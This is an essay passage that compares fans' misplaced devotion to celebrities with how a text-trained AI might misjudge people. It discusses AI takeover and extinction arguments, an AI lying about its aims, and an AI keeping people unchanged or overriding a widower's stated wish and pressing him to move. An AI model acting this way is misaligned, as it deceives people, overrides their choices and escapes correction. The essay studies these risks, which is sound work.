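*Heated Rivalry*, a television romance between two rival ice-hockey players, became hugely popular at the end of 2025. Its lead actors, Hudson Williams and Connor Storrie, found out about the real-person fiction written about them, and both have called it inappropriate, according to the opinion article *Hudson Williams' girlfriend has had to draw a very strange line* (Hui, 2026). Hui adds that people tormented the actors for months because they chose not to disclose their sexuality. The fans who did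 this wanted an answer that would fit the story, or at least settle the question, while the actors wanted to play two men in love without having to explain their own lives.

The pressure has also affected people who never appeared in the show. Williams's girlfriend, Katelyn Larson, is a tattoo artist in Canada who began dating him years before he became famous. He has said she does not want to be in the public eye. In September 2026 she asked people to stop booking appointments at her studio if their only reason was its connection with the show. Visitors had been questioning her colleagues about her and Williams. She was happy for fans to discover the studio through the series, as long as they wanted a tattoo.

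Larson could not do her job properly while she and her colleagues were fending off questions about her boyfriend, though a visitor who wanted only a glimpse of her may have thought he was doing no harm because he had paid for the hour. Other fans may resent her for existing at all, because they want the two actors to be in love and a girlfriend of several years contradicts that story, however happy she makes Williams. This resembles the anger over the WEST. marriages, except that these fans want the star to be with another character rather than with them.

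The team behind another romance series, *Off Campus*, had a similar problem that June, after one of its stars separated from her fiancé. It asked viewers to respect the cast "and the people in their lives", and said it would remove followers who took part in targeted harassment. Hui points out that viewers were judging a five-year relationship from edited clips and public statements.

### Misdirected care and possessiveness

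Misdirected care is sincere but mistaken about what would help, as when someone gives pralines to a nephew with a nut allergy. Possessiveness is a wish to keep someone, or some part of her life, for oneself. One person can feel both, as jealous husbands often do, but possessiveness needn't include any care. The best way to tell them apart is to ask how the fan would react to learning what the public figure really wants and how she is. A fan who cares about her should change his behavior, but a possessive fan might become angrier.

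The clearest examples of misdirected care in Marie's account involve fans who attacked one VTuber on behalf of another. In one case, Gawr Gura, who streams in English, was playing a game with several Hololive colleagues, including Airani Iofifteen, who speaks English and Japanese. Gura's fans decided that she was losing because Iofifteen wasn't interpreting for her, and they abused Iofifteen. Iofifteen, who had come to play, ended up apologising for being useless. When someone asked Gura about it later, she seemed puzzled that anyone thought she had had a bad time. Her fans wanted her to do well, but they might not have attacked Iofifteen if they had asked Gura first.

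The reaction to Rushia was different. Mafumafu told fans that the two did not live together, but her accusers objected to the possibility that she had any partner. More accurate information could have calmed them only if it had shown that she was single. Similarly, the people who wanted refunds after the WEST. weddings were not ignorant of what the men wanted, since they already knew that the men had chosen to marry. They may have had other grievances, and some may have wished the couples well in private.

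There are no good figures on how much of the harm comes from possessiveness and how much from misdirected care. In the cases here, possessiveness seems to explain most of the anger about partners and marriages, and some of the pressure on Swift. Misdirected care probably explains less, though it may be why some fans crowd a star, thinking she enjoys it. The two are hard to separate in complaints like Roan's, because a teenager who hugs a singer without asking may imagine that she would like it, or may not have wondered.

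News reports probably make possessiveness look more important than it is, because they cover a campaign against an idol's wife but not a hundred well-meant letters telling a tired singer to keep going. Some of the harm has little to do with devotion. In July 2026 a group followed Williams to where he was staying in Paris, and Hui says they were allegedly autograph hunters, who sell signatures for a living. "You guys aren't fans," Williams told them. In its *Announcement of Measures Taken to Combat Infringements of Rights* (2026), Cover reported settlements with people who had defamed one of its performers. It called them perpetrators and did not suggest that they had ever liked her. Online abuse may come from devoted fans, rivals' fans, political opponents or people who enjoy being cruel.

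A star can also suffer from fans who care about her and are not mistaken about her. Suppose a singer with five million followers mentions that she has had a bad week, and one follower in a thousand sends a kind message. Each message is welcome, and its sender is right that she is unhappy. But at ten seconds each, she would need nearly 14 hours to read all 5,000.

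## When devotion serves the person, and what corrects it

Devoted fans sometimes help a star in ways that could end the performances they enjoy. Britney Spears's fans campaigned for years against the conservatorship she toured and recorded under, and in 2021 she told a court much of what they had suspected. Nineteen months later, fans called the police to her house because she had deleted her Instagram account.

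### What Spears's fans worked out

In January 2008, hospitals twice held Britney Spears for psychiatric assessment against her will. A court then gave her father, Jamie Spears, and a lawyer, Andrew Wallet, control of her medical care, money and daily life. That December, Jordan Miller, a 19-year-old who ran a fan site, asked how she could tour, record and give interviews if a court considered her incompetent. He signed off with "Free Britney", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saving Britney Spears* (2021), an oral history of the campaign. It was a good question, though it didn't prove the court wrong, since someone can sing well and still be unable to manage her money. But anyone could ask it without guessing at her feelings, because her work and the conservatorship were public.

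Most fans ignored the question for a decade. Kevin Wu, who later helped organise the campaign, says Spears's team persuaded fans that the arrangement was good for her and that they should keep buying albums and tickets. Megan Radford, another organiser, protested outside a 2009 concert in a Free Britney T-shirt, then went in to watch. She told the newspaper that it hadn't occurred to her that she was contributing to the problem.

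Suspicion grew in 2019. Spears's team had cancelled a series of Las Vegas shows a month before the opening, and Wallet had resigned from a post that paid him $426,000 a year, as DW reports. Spears stopped posting on Instagram for three months, then returned with a note about needing "me time". Tess Barker and Barbara Gray, two comedians with a light-hearted podcast about her Instagram account, noticed that she had typed a smiley face instead of her usual emojis. Reports followed that she had entered a mental health facility. A man then left the podcast a voicemail in which he said he had been a paralegal for a lawyer on the case and that she was in the facility against her will. Barker and Gray asked him to prove where he had worked, and in April they broadcast his message.

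Some of the other evidence was much weaker. Spears once posted a picture of a hole in a brick wall by the sea with the words "There's always a way out!!", and some people took it as a hint that she wanted her freedom, according to Rolling Stone's *#FreeBritney*. Others reportedly saw calls for help in her eyelashes or her yellow clothes. But a contented woman might also post a seaside picture or wear yellow, so fans could hardly tell from these signs whether Spears was content.

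Spears addressed the court by phone on 23 June 2021. According to the transcript in Mossburg's *Read the full transcript of Britney Spears’ court hearing statement*, she said her managers forced her to tour in 2018 by threatening to sue her. She said that after she turned down the new Las Vegas show, a therapist put her on lithium, which made her feel drunk, and she was then sent to a facility where she had to attend sessions ten hours a day. She also said her team would not let her see a doctor to have a contraceptive device removed. "I've lied and told the whole world, I'm okay," she told the court. The next day she apologised on Instagram for pretending to be okay, as Waite (2021) reports in *Britney Spears addresses her social media use after conservatorship hearing*.

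These were accusations, not court findings, but nobody was better placed to say that she was miserable and wanted the arrangement to end, and fans had been right about both. They had also been partly right to doubt her posts. The New Yorker reported that July that a team vetted them, according to Garrison's *A New Investigation Confirmed Britney's IG Posts Are Run By A Team*. But Spears said nothing in court about coded messages. A fan who relied on the yellow clothes reached a true conclusion, but would have reached it just as confidently if she had been well.

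### How much the campaign mattered

The conservatorship ended within months after Spears spoke. At the next hearing the judge let her choose her own lawyer, who asked the court to remove her father. In September her father himself asked to end the arrangement, and in November the judge ended it. The immediate cause was therefore Spears's own statement, with help from the lawyer she chose.

But she had tried before. KQED reports that she wanted to consider removing her father as early as 2014. She told the judge in 2021 that she had described her treatment at an earlier hearing, from four pages of notes, and had not felt heard "on any level". In the roughly two years between those hearings, the campaign had grown from a podcast audience into an international movement, and a television documentary, *Framing Britney Spears*, had brought its questions to a much wider audience. People posted half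 a million tweets with the campaign's slogan on the day she spoke, according to the Oudtshoorn Courant (2021).

Spears said she had stayed silent because she thought nobody would believe her, just as she had not believed Paris Hilton's account of abuse at a school. By 2021 a great many people were ready to believe her, which may have made it easier for her to speak and harder for the court to leave things as they were. We can't know what would have happened without the fans, but they probably deserve a substantial share of the credit.

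She also appears to have wanted their help. In a September 2020 court filing, her lawyer wrote that she "welcomes and appreciates the informed support of her many fans". He was appointed by the court rather than chosen by her, but he had no obvious reason to invent this.

### Calls to the police

Spears deleted her Instagram account in January 2023, more than a year after the conservatorship ended, and concerned fans called the police. "There's been suspicious activity online and now her account has been deleted," one fan tells them in a video quoted in The Week's *Britney Spears reportedly 'annoyed' after fans call police to conduct wellness check*. The article adds that she deleted her account regularly. The sheriff's office confirmed that fans had called and said Spears was safe. According to CNN's *Britney Spears asks fans to respect her privacy* (2023), she described the calls as "prank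 phone calls" and wrote that "this time things went a little too far and my privacy was invaded". She added that the news coverage had left her feeling "gaslit and bullied".

In 2019, fans correctly treated a change in her posting as a warning. The same habit misled them in 2023 because a deleted account was such weak evidence about her safety. Suppose a singer deletes her account three times a year for ordinary reasons, and once in ten years because she is in danger. Only one of her 31 deletions in a decade is due to danger, so the chance that any particular deletion means she is in danger is about 3%.

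A worried fan who called the police whenever there was a 3% chance that a woman's life was at stake would send them to her door needlessly about 30 times for each time she needed help. The visits would be unpleasant for anyone, and worse for a woman who had only recently regained the right to run her own life.

Her then husband, Sam Asghari, denied controlling her social media but told photographers that the fans who worried about it were "just being protective", according to Uproxx. Their worry was understandable given her history, but it didn't make calling the police sensible.

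Some social media users have since stopped treating anything Spears says as evidence. The media scholar Ed Katrak Spencer described theories that a body double or AI has replaced her, according to Snurb.info's *Can Music Fans Ever Leave Britney Alone?*, notes on a 2024 conference. In January 2025 Spears answered people who call her a clone with "I wish I was that interesting", according to The Express Tribune's *Britney Spears addresses clone conspiracy theories* (2025). Her son Jayden called the idea "ridiculous" in July 2026, according to Mix Nation's *Britney Spears’ Son Weighs In On Wild Conspiracy Theory About Singer* (2026). Some people who spread these theories are probably joking or looking for clicks. But anyone who sincerely believes that a double writes her posts will dismiss her denials as the double's work, so she cannot correct them.

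### A-SOUL and the woman who played Carol

TikTok's owner ByteDance and the agency Yuehua Entertainment launched A-SOUL, a Chinese group of five singing VTubers, in 2020. The group's slogan promised that its house would never collapse. In Chinese, an idol's house is said to collapse when a scandal ruins their image. One fan told Varsity, a student magazine in Hong Kong, that he probably wouldn't have become a fan if the members had been real people.

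On 10 May 2022, the group's managers announced that one character, Carol, would stop streaming because of her "health and academic plans", according to Dao Insights' *ByteDance faces backlash for exploiting employees behind its hit virtual girl group*. Complaints from her performer's private social media accounts then went viral. The performer described being bullied and working seven days a week for 7,000 yuan (roughly US$1,000) a month. Hundreds of thousands of fans unsubscribed in protest, according to Sixth Tone's *The Real People Behind China’s Virtual Idols* (2022), an opinion article arguing that fans see the performer as an idol's soul.

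The managers apologised and published documents about the end of the performer's contract, but denied any bullying. They said performers received a base salary, benefits and 10% of livestream income, and promised never to give Carol a new performer (TechNode, 2022).

The performer's pay did not affect how Carol looked or sounded, so fans who were angry about it were angry on the performer's behalf. Others may mainly have been upset at losing Carol. The fans of retired VTubers whom Lee and colleagues studied mostly grieved, but A-SOUL's fans also had an employer to blame and a way to put pressure on it.

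It is less clear that the pressure helped her. The promise not to recast Carol protected the character and may have shown respect for the performer, but it did not give her back her job or raise what she had earned. A boycott could also hurt the four remaining performers if it reduced the livestream income that paid them.

### When the news is bad

Carol's performer and Spears both came across as victims, so fans could easily take their side. Fans find it harder to accept news that a star has behaved badly. Eagar, a researcher interviewed for RNZ's *Why celebrity scandals can leave us feeling shattered*, says fans can ignore the scandal until it fades, justify what the star did, or "divorce" the star, which hurts most when the bond is strong.

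The largest study here concerns Logan Paul, an American YouTuber with about 15 million subscribers at the time. On 31 December 2017 he posted a video in which he filmed and joked about the body of a man who had killed himself. He apologised in another video two days later. For *Followers Forever*, Karg, Lim and Schnall (2022) collected the comments on the apology and on seven videos from the week before the scandal. They used software trained on 1,000 hand-classified comments to judge the attitudes of 36,464 people who had commented both before and after.

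Of these, 77% supported Paul after the apology, while 16% expressed anger and 4% disgust. How warmly people had written about him beforehand was the best predictor of their support, much better than how many of the seven videos they had commented on. In a wider comparison, 74% of people who had commented before the scandal supported him, against 52% of those who had not.

Karg and colleagues conclude that committed fans failed to revise their view of Paul's character, perhaps because they had praised him in public and found that praise hard to take back. That may be true of many, but the fans were commenting on an apology, and a fan can forgive someone without denying that he did wrong.

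The 77% also leaves out people who stopped watching Paul without saying so. About 170,000 people had commented on the earlier videos, and only 27% of them commented on the apology. Most of the rest probably just seldom comment, but anyone who gave up on Paul and never watched the apology would be among them.

Supporting him was not quite the same as feeling compassion for him, which only 44% expressed. Among people equally supportive after the scandal, those who had liked him more beforehand were slightly less likely to express compassion, though this result was barely statistically significant.

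The reason for an attachment may matter as much as its strength. Karg and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Stoker of reactions to the American politician Gary Hart, who had an extramarital affair while running for president. Democrats who backed him for his policies approved of him more after the scandal than before. Those who backed him only because they preferred him to his two rivals turned against him more sharply than most Republicans did.

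The kind of bond can matter too. A study of celebrity infidelity reported by PsyPost (2023) compared fans who saw their favourite star as a romantic partner with fans who saw the star as a friend. Among women, the romantic fans were more troubled by the infidelity, but among men they were less troubled. The study controlled for the strength of the bond, so strength alone can't explain the difference.

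Jones, Cronin and Piacentini (2022), in *Celebrity Brand Break-up*, describe two ways people keep supporting a star after a scandal. They may rationalise, persuading themselves that what the star did was not so harmful, or decouple, condemning what the star did while still admiring the work. Jones and colleagues think decoupling is easier for casual viewers, because devoted fans are drawn to the private person as well as the performer. Other research found that strongly identified fans are more likely to use both strategies, so the question is open.

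Their own evidence comes from interviews with 15 viewers of *House of Cards*, about a year after allegations of sexual misconduct against its star, Kevin Spacey. (A London jury acquitted him of sexual offences in 2023.) The lead author, a Spacey fan for 25 years, also kept a diary while rewatching his films. A study this small can't show how common any reaction is, but it gives a good idea of what leaving was like for people who partly wanted to stay.

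Lee, a 23-year-old designer, watched one of Spacey's films alone so he wouldn't have to justify it to anyone. The lead author took down a signed photograph and wondered whether fans like him had encouraged Spacey by enjoying his sinister roles. Simon, a musician, admitted he felt almost more disappointment at losing a character than sympathy for the alleged victims, and was horrified to hear himself say so. Much of what these fans describe is their own loss, or their worry about how they would look.

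A fan who decouples can keep the persona while giving up on the person, and a fan who leaves may give up both. Neither describes a fan who condemns what a star did but still wants his life to go well, as a mother might with a son in prison. Researchers studying whether fans care about a disgraced star should also ask whether they want his life to go well.

### Four conditions

Fans seem better able to respond to the person rather than the persona when she can speak freely and when they have facts from outside her public image, give more weight to what she says now than to that image, and accept that the persona might end. The table compares the cases.

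| Case | Could she speak freely? | Did fans have outside facts? | Did they put her present word first? | Did they accept that the persona might end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears before her court statement | Hardly | Yes | No, they doubted her posts | Some did |
| Spears after her court statement | More than before | Yes | Yes | Leading campaigners said so |
| The 2023 police calls | Yes | Very few | No | They were alarmed when she went quiet |
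| Carol's performer | Partly, in private posts that spread | Yes, but disputed | Many did | Many unsubscribed |

A few famous cases can't prove that these conditions matter, and not all of the conditions were necessary. Spears's fans were right about her before she could speak freely, because they had evidence from the cancelled shows, the resignation and the voicemail. Facts aren't always enough, either, since Logan Paul's followers could easily find out what he had done, and most of those who commented still supported him.

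Spring 2021 is a hard case for the rule about her present word. Spears wrote on Instagram that she was embarrassed by *Framing Britney Spears* and had cried for two weeks. PinkNews' *Britney Spears denounces conspiracy theory she has no control over her Instagram* (2021) reports that fans insisted someone else must have written the post, and that she replied that she wrote her own posts. If fans had judged how she was by her posts alone, they might have dropped the campaign less than three months before she told the court that she had been lying about being happy.

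But the post about the documentary may have been sincere. She could have been embarrassed to see the worst years of her life on television and still have wanted her freedom. Fans had good reason to doubt her when she said she was fine, but much less reason to decide that she couldn't have disliked a film they liked.

Fans should therefore give her word the most weight when she can speak freely, and outside facts can help them judge whether she can. In spring 2021 her father still controlled her money and she couldn't choose her own lawyer. By January 2023 neither was true, and fans had no comparable reason to discount what she said. The recognition respect that Archer and Robb ask of fans would include believing her when she said she wanted privacy.

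Several South Korean performers have personally corrected claims about themselves, according to The Korea Times' *Korean stars are done staying silent* (October 2026). When a commenter suggested that the singer and actor Son Dam-bi had used a weight-loss drug after giving birth, she replied that she had exercised and watched her diet. The commenter apologised. After Lee Ji-hye, a singer and television personality, posted a photograph of 11 bags of bread from a famous bakery, people complained that she had bought up its stock. She said that the bags belonged to several members of her staff, named each bag's owner and posted pictures of the group queuing.

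Son offered only her word, while Lee also gave facts that others could check. Their critics were not necessarily fans, but the same methods could work with fans who are mistaken about a star and willing to listen.

Yunho, of the pop duo TVXQ, writes to fans on Bubble, a subscription messaging service. One fan complained that he should appear at least once a month. He replied that he was doing his best, and told people who had no respect for him to leave. Some fans said that he had written this in July and had been active on the service since. Opinion was divided, and some people thought he had been too harsh with paying customers. The fan was right about how often he wrote. Yunho could decide how much he was willing to give, but that didn't settle what subscribers were entitled to for their money.

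Accepting that a persona might end is the hardest condition to check, because people can easily claim to accept it. Spears told the court that she deserved a break of two or three years to do what she wanted. Miller, who had first written "Free Britney" in 2008, said in 2021 that he looked forward to celebrating her music "if she decides to return to the stage", and if he meant it, he accepted that she might not.

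## What the comparison predicts for an AI that learned about people from text

A large language model learns about people much as a fan learns about a star, from a record that somebody chose to make. Before it talks to anyone, its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, articles, posts and conversations. If this training gives the model some concern for people, that concern might go wrong in the same ways as a fan's.

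### The argument in four premises

1. A language model meets people mainly as text.
2. The text is a selected and performed record of their lives.
3. Care that forms on such a record may be about the record itself, or it may be about people but take bad guidance from the record.
4. A system with enough power could serve the record at the expense of living people.

The first premise fits the early stage of training better than what follows. Developers later adjust the model, partly using people's ratings of its answers, and after release it interacts with users. But most of its information about human life still comes from the early stage.

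The second premise is easy to overstate. A streamer who posts on most of her good days and few of her bad ones misleads her followers, but her posts reflect only one person's habits. A model's training text also includes divorce papers, anonymous confessions and gossip about people who would have preferred silence. Its millions of writers choose what to include for different reasons, so some of their distortions cancel out, but the ones most writers share remain. For example, hardly anyone describes an uneventful day, and people who recover from an illness tend to leave the forums where they wrote about it.

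The third premise covers two failures. The AI might care about the wrong thing, or it might care about the right thing but be guided by a false picture of it. Evans thought that a body of information is about whatever caused most of it. People caused the text the AI learned from, which is a fair reason to think that its learned care would be about people, however distorted its picture of them. But a fan cares about a particular woman, whereas a newly trained model has not interacted with anyone, so it could at most care about human beings in general.

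Kripke argued that words for natural kinds work much like names. People who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales. If the care an AI learns from text works this way, it is care for actual human beings. If it works like a description, it is care for whatever best fits the text's account of a human being, and something other than a human might one day fit that account better.

The fourth premise describes only a possibility. Fans who were wrong about Britney Spears could do little more than post about her or call the police, and an assistant that drafts emails can do even less. The argument matters most for systems that people put in charge of important decisions, or that take charge themselves.

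### A narrow target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, expect AI to be far more dangerous than a misguided fan. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone uses today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that outthinks humans at almost everything, everyone will die. They doubt that it would care about people at all, but in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online essay that accompanies the book, they consider what would happen if it cared a little.

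Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up millions of preferences from its training text, including one for "free people getting what they want". It spends perhaps a billionth of the universe's resources on this preference, which could still turn out badly for people because the phrase has many readings. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, or fulfill spiteful wishes as faithfully as loving ones. It might govern people for thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and think reality would be stranger.

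The preference would also have to coexist with the AI's other preferences. Most people who love nature would be glad to get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would likewise have "some edits it wants to make to those humans". Some of Taylor Swift's fans similarly wanted her to keep the songs and drop the politics, but she could ignore them.

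In the parasocial argument, an AI may sincerely care about people but be misled by the record of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would worry even if the text were a flawless account of human life, because they think training produces drives only loosely related to what is in the text. In another of the book's online essays, they accept that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but say that this "doesn't help much". *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* traces kindness to accidents of human ancestry, such as life in small tribes whose members had limited ability to deceive one another. An AI that started out kind might also lose its kindness as it changed itself.

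We can't tell how likely an AI is to adopt a bad reading by counting how many there are. "Look after my mother while I'm away" also has countless readings, and most neighbours get it roughly right. Yudkowsky and Soares would say neighbours manage this because they already share so many values with the person asking. So the disagreement is largely about how much of that shared background a model learns from text.

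### A trillionth part of kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued with Soares about this in a 2023 online discussion that Soares had started. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to treating extinction as nearly certain, because an AI that was even very slightly kind might spare humanity.

Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what weaker beings want. He thought people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, as well as enjoying the look of cows in a field, though people will still kill cows for a good enough reason. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have been able to examine, and he thought they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on such kindness. He therefore found it odd to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.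 Models also learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward the models for at least seeming kind.

Even a trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly 20 times the power humanity uses today. Keeping the Earth sunlit takes more, nearly half a billionth. These figures fit Christiano's view that at a trillionth people might survive only as stored minds, while at a billionth nobody would have to die.

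Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in precisely the right way, could give people an enjoyable future, but he thought the right way would be hard to find. He argued that giving a baby whatever it wants isn't good for it, and that an AI that granted adults' wishes might ruin all but the most careful of them. Christiano answered that ordinary kind people handle this problem by trying something else when the creatures they want to help hate the help.

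Soares then described a subtler failure, in which people agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. This can happen without AI. A singer may agree to another tour each year for ten years and end up with a life she would have turned down at 20.

Soares also doubted that even humans have the kindness Christiano described. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted, and the aliens might not see this as a favour.

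Oliver Habryka, another participant, suspected that an AI's idea of kindness would change as it reflected, and that it might come to be kind to an idealised human instead of existing ones. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind better than any living person at producing internet text. This comes close to the parasocial worry, because the AI would care about a picture of people drawn from text instead of the people who wrote it. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about the effect of reflection. He expected that many humans, after long thought, would still want to preserve anyone who wanted to go on living.

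Other people pointed out that a larger preference can outweigh a small one. Humans, for example, spend money on animal welfare but much more on meat. If many AI systems competed for resources, those that spent nothing on humans might also outcompete the rest.

The argument made Soares think it slightly more plausible that an AI would keep people and warp them to suit itself, perhaps with a chance of at least one in a thousand.

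Christiano's point about trying something else seems good, because it doesn't require an AI to solve the philosophy of human values first. Gawr Gura's fans could have spared Airani Iofifteen a miserable evening by asking Gura whether she minded losing. They were sincere and still didn't ask, so slight kindness doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. One commenter thought that people had learned to care well partly because the victims of bad care could object and force a change. If a man helps his friend in a way she hates, she will soon tell him. People might have no such power over a superintelligence.

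### Telling a person from a portrait

A capable language model can explain that a person is more than their portrayal in text, that people get tired, hide things and change their minds, and that a memoir leaves out most of a life. Its training text includes exposés, published diaries and late apologies, which show thousands of cases where a public image turned out to be false.

The model may therefore have an advantage over a fan. A man who follows one streamer sees only her posts, while a model has learned from many people who posted cheerfully and later wrote franker accounts, so it could roughly estimate how much to discount cheerfulness. It would still have little evidence about people who never wrote a franker account, but its guess might well be better than the devoted follower's.

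A model also has a concept of human welfare when developers try to shape its goals, which gives them a target closer to the right one. Evolution favoured early humans who passed on their genes, but those humans had no concept of a gene, so they ended up wanting sex, food and status.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* that an AI could understand exactly what people mean by duty to one's parents and still care about its own, different version of that duty. It might value its makers deeply and express this by "freezing us in amber" or keeping people alive against their will.

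Someone can understand people without caring about them, as a skilled con man does. What a system cares about is therefore separate from the knowledge that guides its care. Greater knowledge should better guide a system that already wants living people to fare well, because the system has a reason to use everything it knows about them. But knowing exactly what a person is won't make a system that wants something else want that person's good.

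In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes the worry about alien drives seriously but finds it less troubling than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety work, because those systems don't need long-term goals that would remain safe however hard they pursued them. For the same reason, a somewhat distorted picture of people should do limited harm in an assistant that plans a holiday, and much more in a system that is redesigning a country.

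### How a model differs from a fan

Human attachment and jealousy evolved long before television, and fans feel both toward their favourite stars, but an AI model may have neither. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an online essay about Anthropic's model Claude, traces human empathy to a history of living among relatives and to a brain that partly reproduces the feelings it sees in someone else, both of which a model lacks.

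A story later added to the essay describes an actor who copies a grieving man so well that nobody can tell them apart. A doctor offers to cure the man's parent for $100,000. The man hands over everything he has, but the actor, who was only playing a part, refuses.

One commenter objected that a newly trained model has no actor behind the role. On that view, training on human text copies human psychology into the model, including much of what makes people kind. The commenter also pointed out that most members of a hunter-gatherer band were not close relatives, so family ties can't fully explain why people care about each other.

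Whichever of them is right, the answer should apply to jealousy as well as kindness. If a model can't acquire human concern because it lacks the biology, it shouldn't acquire a jilted fan's rage either. If it can learn human psychology from text, it may acquire some of both. Expecting it to pick up the vices without the virtues requires a further reason.

Models also talk directly with users. A star can't correct five million followers one by one, but a user can tell a model that it has misunderstood her, and it can correct itself in its next reply. This could fix many of the kinds of mistakes that last for years among fans. But it doesn't help a tenant whose landlord consults an AI about her, because she never speaks to it.

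A star can't retrain her fans the way developers can retrain a model. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar point against the comparison with evolution, since no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and make changes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that worked on an AI weak enough to test safely may fail on one that could kill everyone, because the two are in different situations. Kraus thinks they haven't explained why the change between the two should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, developers should have more chances to notice that their methods are failing.

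The problem is also worse for an AI because copies of a model share the same training, so millions of them could make the same mistake about the same kind of person at once. Fans, by contrast, misunderstand a star in different ways and argue with one another about her.

### Four predictions

If an AI's learned care resembles a fan's devotion, we would expect four kinds of behaviour. The table lists evidence that would count for and against each.

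| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the image | The system steers people back towards the way its text describes them | It helps them change, and revises its picture |
| Letting old text outrank a person's present word | It sets aside what she clearly and freely tells it, because most people in the text wanted something else | It accepts her answer, or looks for facts about her in particular |
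| Accepting simulated people as substitutes | It treats a simulated user's satisfaction as success | It checks with the person herself |
| Hostility towards people who diverge from the image | It treats them worse for being different | It helps them as well as anyone else |

### Keeping people as the text describes them

Suppose a model that gives careers advice today was trained only on text from 1950 or earlier, in which most married women want to keep house. If a married woman told it that she would like to be an engineer, it might infer that she was restless or unhappy at home and gently steer her back there, believing this was for her own good. It could do this without any attachment to the old image of married women, simply by inferring what she wants from what women like her used to want.

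Live users and retraining should both help correct the error, since women would complain and newer text would describe women who are engineers. But the correction could be slow if many women had taken the advice, because the newer text would describe their lives too.

The prediction therefore holds in a mild form, in which the model's picture of people lags behind how they are now. The severe form, in which an AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, would require an AI that nobody could change any longer. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think it matters much more that an AI lets people correct it than that it knows exactly what humans want.

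### Old text against a person's own word

An 80-year-old widower's daughter has asked him to move in with her. He tells his AI assistant that he would rather live alone. Suppose 30% of widowers in his position really do prefer this, but the contented ones seldom write about it, so the assistant's training text suggests that only 5% do. Suppose also that a man who prefers living alone says so 90% of the time, while a man who would secretly like company says so 5% of the time, out of pride. The widower's statement is then 18 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, and

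odds that he prefers living alone = odds before he spoke × 18

The true figure gives odds of 30/70 × 18, or nearly 8 to 1, so it is 89% likely that he means what he says. The figure in the text gives odds of 5/95 × 18, or a probability of just under 49%. The assistant would then conclude that he probably wants to move, and might help his daughter persuade him.

The numbers are invented, but an assistant that sincerely wanted the best for him could make this mistake without any jealousy, possessiveness or alien drives. Being able to talk to him helps less than one might hope, because the assistant discounts what he says. Asking him again wouldn't help much either, since a proud man would give the same answer. The assistant would do better to look at facts about him in particular, such as how he spends his weeks and whether he enjoys his visits to his daughter.

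Of the four predictions, this one holds up best under the comparison. Developers can train a model to give people's own statements more weight, but they can also overdo it. A streamer whose work is making her ill may insist on carrying on, and an assistant that always agreed with her wouldn't help her. It would be reasonable for the assistant to tell her when it disagrees and let her decide. The widower is also entitled to choose where he lives, even if the assistant is right that he would be happier with company.

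### Simulated people

Developers already build simulated people. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that answer surveys in place of people and others that show how people might use a new product before its release. These can save time and money. But if a company tests its assistant on simulated users who learned about people from similar text, the users are likely to share the assistant's mistakes. For example, if the assistant wrongly assumes that a widower would be delighted to move in with his daughter, a simulated widower would probably respond as if he were.

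The essay on Claude suggests a far more extreme version, in which an AI that cared only about playing a caring character might prefer a world full of digital, human-like beings because they would give it more engaging conversations than real people do. Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a sample chatbot called Mink. The *mink* entry in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, an index to the blog, quotes a reviewer of the book who imagines Mink lying about its aims "even if it really wants perfect optimized partners".

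A model's lack of human attachment makes this prediction more plausible. A man who loves a woman in Kraut's sense won't accept a substitute for her, but a system that had learned only to value good conversations would have no reason to refuse one. It could know that a simulation was not the woman and still be content with it, much as Neuro-sama's fans enjoy her company while knowing that no human is performing her.

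If simulated people had experiences, their lives might matter for their own sake, but their happiness would not benefit the people they had replaced. The modest version of the prediction still holds, because the practice already exists and developers have reasons to expand it. The extreme version requires an AI that cares about the wrong thing and has the power to rebuild the world around that thing. We can't estimate how likely that is from the evidence on fans.

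### Anger at people who change

The prediction that a model would become hostile has the weakest support. Some of Rushia's fans felt betrayed, and some people who harassed reincarnated VTubers blamed them for leaving. A model has spent no money on its users, has no rival for them, and may not remember last week's conversation, so it is hard to see what would make it feel betrayed.

An AI could still imitate the feeling. Its training text contains many spurned lovers and furious fans, and a model playing a devoted companion might say similar things when a user mentions a new boyfriend. That could frighten the user whether or not the model felt anything. A powerful system might also push people aside because they obstructed its plans for them, but it could do that without anger.

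Retraining also works best against hostility, because users notice it and complain. The other failures can look like kindness. The widower's daughter, for instance, might well thank the assistant for persuading him.

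## What experiments on language models show so far

Nobody has directly tested whether a model's learned care is directed at people or at their portrayals in text. The closest experiments test how well a model can stand in for a particular person, whether chatbots go along with users who are growing too attached to them, and whether a model acts differently when it learns that someone is real.

### How well a record predicts a person

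A digital twin is a language model that receives a long record of one person's answers and answers new questions as that person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 American adults, who each spent about two and a half hours answering some 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They held back each person's answers to 88 of the questions, gave a model the rest and had it predict the missing answers. Participants later answered those 88 questions again.

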